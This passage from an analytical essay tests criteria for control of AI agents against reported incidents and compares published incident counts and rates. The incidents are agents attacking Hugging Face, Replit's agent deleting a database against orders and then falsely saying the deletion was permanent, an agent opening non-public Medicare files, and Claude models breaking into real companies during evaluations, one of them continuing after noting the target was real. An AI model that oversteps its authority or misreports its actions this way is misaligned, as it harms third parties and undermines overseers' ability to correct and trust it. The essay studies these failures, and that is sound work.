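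Accounts also differ on the motive. The Decoder says the agents aimed to steal test solutions, while METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Many already had the right answers but thought a second check would disqualify them. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have raised any agent's score. The motive makes little difference to the question of control, since OpenAI had authorised neither aim.

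The severity criterion gives an odd result here. No published damage estimate comes near Stix and colleagues' $1.4 billion, and people did regain control, so under the stricter definitions this was a malfunction. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot" that loss-of-control incidents are now possible, which doesn't make clear whether it considers this one. A definition that excludes 700 agents knowingly attacking another company for days doesn't help much in deciding whether OpenAI controlled them.

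### A permission the user misunderstood

In September 2026 the reviewer Matt Robb was using Muse, Meta's assistant, to sell a keyboard. Mint reports that Muse accepted an offer of $600 and gave the buyer Robb's pickup address. Robb later realised that he had chosen "Always" in Muse's permission prompt, but he had thought it would still check with him before accepting an offer. Meta replied that Muse had not breached its privacy controls, and said it would make the prompt clearer.

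Whether Muse stayed within its authority depends on whether we go by the setting or by what Robb thought it meant. According to the record, he had granted the permission. Under agency law, the answer would depend on what a reasonable agent would have thought he wanted. "Always" is decent evidence for Meta's reading, although Meta's promise to reword the prompt suggests that others could misread it too.

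Robb didn't have control under the other criteria either. He could have changed the setting at any time but had no reason to, and sharing an address with a buyer can't be undone. Muse also didn't respond to his wish to be asked, because its only evidence of his wishes indicated that he didn't want to be asked.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition comes closest to explaining what went wrong, since nobody seems to have had both the understanding and the responsibility. Meta's designers presumably knew what "Always" did, but not what Robb believed it did. Robb was responsible for the sale but misunderstood the setting. A prompt reading "accept offers without asking me again" would probably have prevented the incident. It is not obvious that a better-designed agent, given the same setting, would have refused to do anything this one did.

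### Limits that nothing enforced

Replit's agent had much clearer instructions. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was using it to build an application and had told it to make no more changes without his permission. Lemkin said in public posts that it deleted his production database anyway, which held records on more than a thousand executives, and then told him that he could not undo the deletion. He tried, and recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said that the company would separate development and production databases.

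On the authority view, the deletion was uncontrolled because Lemkin had expressly forbidden it. The ability to correct the agent is harder to assess. Lemkin could reverse the deletion, so in one sense he never lost control of its effects. But he would have lost the data if he had believed the agent's claim that the deletion was permanent. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Paul Cragg of the security company NormCyber advises firms never to treat an agent's account of its work as the record, and to keep logs that the agent can't alter. The same caution applies to an agent's claims about whether its mistakes can be reversed.

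In the Medicare case, the agent crossed a limit set by another organisation. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI model was researching public statistics, had trouble finding them, and opened non-public files on a portal of Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI noticed in August and disclosed it in September. According to Mint, OpenAI said that the agent had acted without permission and that there was no evidence it had seen patient-level records, personal information or credentials. ITPro describes the same event as hacking a national healthcare database. The two descriptions would call for very different responses, and the milder one comes from OpenAI itself.

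Even a user who had told the agent to get the statistics by any means could not have authorised this, because the files weren't the user's to open. The case depends on whether the portal's owner gave permission. A test based only on the user's wishes would miss that, since the agent was still looking for what the user wanted. A test based on harm would also miss it, at least as OpenAI describes the case.

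### Real companies in a simulated exercise

After OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. The testers had told the models to break into fictional targets in a simulation that supposedly had no internet access, and had set no limits on where to look. But the models did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that provided the environment.

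The authority view gives a mixed result for this case. None of the three organisations had agreed to a test, so every entry was unauthorised. But Anthropic had asked for an attack and had wrongly told the models that nothing they could reach was real. A human security tester given the same briefing might reasonably have thought that attacking the targets was allowed, so to that extent the models overreached without being at fault.

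That excuse stopped applying as evidence built up that the targets were real, and the three models then behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that had the same name as the fictional target and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In each of its four runs, it wrote at some point that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. Claude Mythos 5 wrote that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. It published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran within about an hour. The third, an unreleased research model, broke into one company's application, concluded that the company was real, and stopped without being told to.

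This is close to the test recommended under the tracking view, which is to see whether the behaviour changes when the relevant fact changes. The research model passed, but late, and Opus 4.7 failed. Anthropic rightly cautions that three incidents with different scenarios are not a controlled comparison. It suggests newer models may respond better, but says it would need more tests to be confident.

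Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. That seems generous for Opus 4.7. The open connection explains how the model reached a real company, but not why it carried on after writing that the company was real. Anthropic says the model assumed the real system was part of the exercise, but Anthropic's own account includes that reasoning in only two of the four runs.

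A person could have stopped any of these runs, but nobody knew there was a reason to. Anthropic found these incidents on 23 and 24 July, though the earliest dated from April. It halted all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing. According to Mint, a review in September found a fourth incident, from January.

Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that Google and Meta have had similar incidents, also in tests with Irregular and because of a connection that should not have been there. One Gemini model got into the systems of three companies. These incidents are better evidence about the models, which came from three developers and all attacked what they found, than about test environments. They aren't independent evidence that test environments in general are poorly isolated, since the same firm was involved each time.

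### Where the views part

The next table gives a verdict on each case under each criterion. "Yes" always counts in favour of control, so in the last column it means the harm stayed below the thresholds for a severe loss of control.

| Case | Within authority? | Correctable in time? | Responsive to the relevant reasons? | Did someone answer for it? | Harm below the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
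| **Bun port** | Almost entirely | Yes | Yes, after corrections | Yes | Yes |
| **Meta's Muse** | By the setting, yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Replit** | No | Only by restoring the data | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Anthropic's evaluations** | No | No | One model of three, late | Yes | Yes |
| **Medicare portal** | No | No | Apparently not | Yes | Yes |
| **Hugging Face** | No | No | No, with a few exceptions | Yes | Yes |

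The last two columns don't vary, so those criteria can't separate the Bun port from the attack on Hugging Face. This is partly because we know about most of these cases from a company that admitted responsibility, which guarantees that somebody answers for the agent. For four days in July nobody knew who had attacked Hugging Face, and if that had lasted, the attack would have differed from the other cases on the fourth criterion. "Answered for it" is looser here than legal responsibility. Anthropic said it would approach the fixes as though the responsibility were its alone, but no court has decided that, and Hugging Face's chief executive has said only that he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part.

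The first three criteria agree on the Bun port and on Hugging Face. They also mostly agree on Replit and Medicare, though only the authority criterion explains why the Medicare files were off limits, and only the ability to correct the agent distinguishes a database that Lemkin could restore from one that he couldn't. The main disagreement is over Muse, where the record of authority conflicts with everything Robb wanted. In Anthropic's tests, all six entries were wrong by the authority criterion, but responsiveness to reasons distinguishes the model that stopped from the one that didn't.

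### Counts and rates

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both went beyond its scope and tried to deceive someone or avoid detection. The list covers only agents that knowingly overreached, so it would leave out Muse, and probably any of Anthropic's runs in which the model believed throughout that its target was simulated. Nobody knows how many agent runs the 44 cases came from, so the list can't show how common such behaviour is. The share involving deception could be too high because deceptive cases are memorable, or too low because agents that deceive people successfully don't get onto the list.

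We can calculate a rate only if we know the number of runs. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8% of runs. With so few runs, the true rate for the same kind of test could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 14%. The actions also seem to cluster, since we would expect 19 actions spread at random across 122 runs to fall in about 18 of them, not 10. This fits the idea that an agent that has gone wrong once is more likely to do so again in the same run.

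Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 come to about one in 23,500, nearly 2,000 times lower than AISI's figure. The two figures aren't directly comparable because AISI counted any unsanctioned action, while Anthropic looked for models that had reached the internet and broken into a real organisation, which requires an open connection as well as a model that attempts the break-in. Neither figure measures how often agents do these things in ordinary office work.

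The number of known cases is still rising. Tom's Guide reports that by 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its models might have bypassed their security controls or otherwise affected their websites, and that it expected to notify more. ITPro reports that OpenAI and Anthropic could be investigating tens of thousands of breaches, but it doesn't define a breach, and an event under investigation may turn out not to be one.

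Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI also dropped the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. If the report is right, OpenAI used the first criterion to decide on a release without waiting for the model to cause serious harm.
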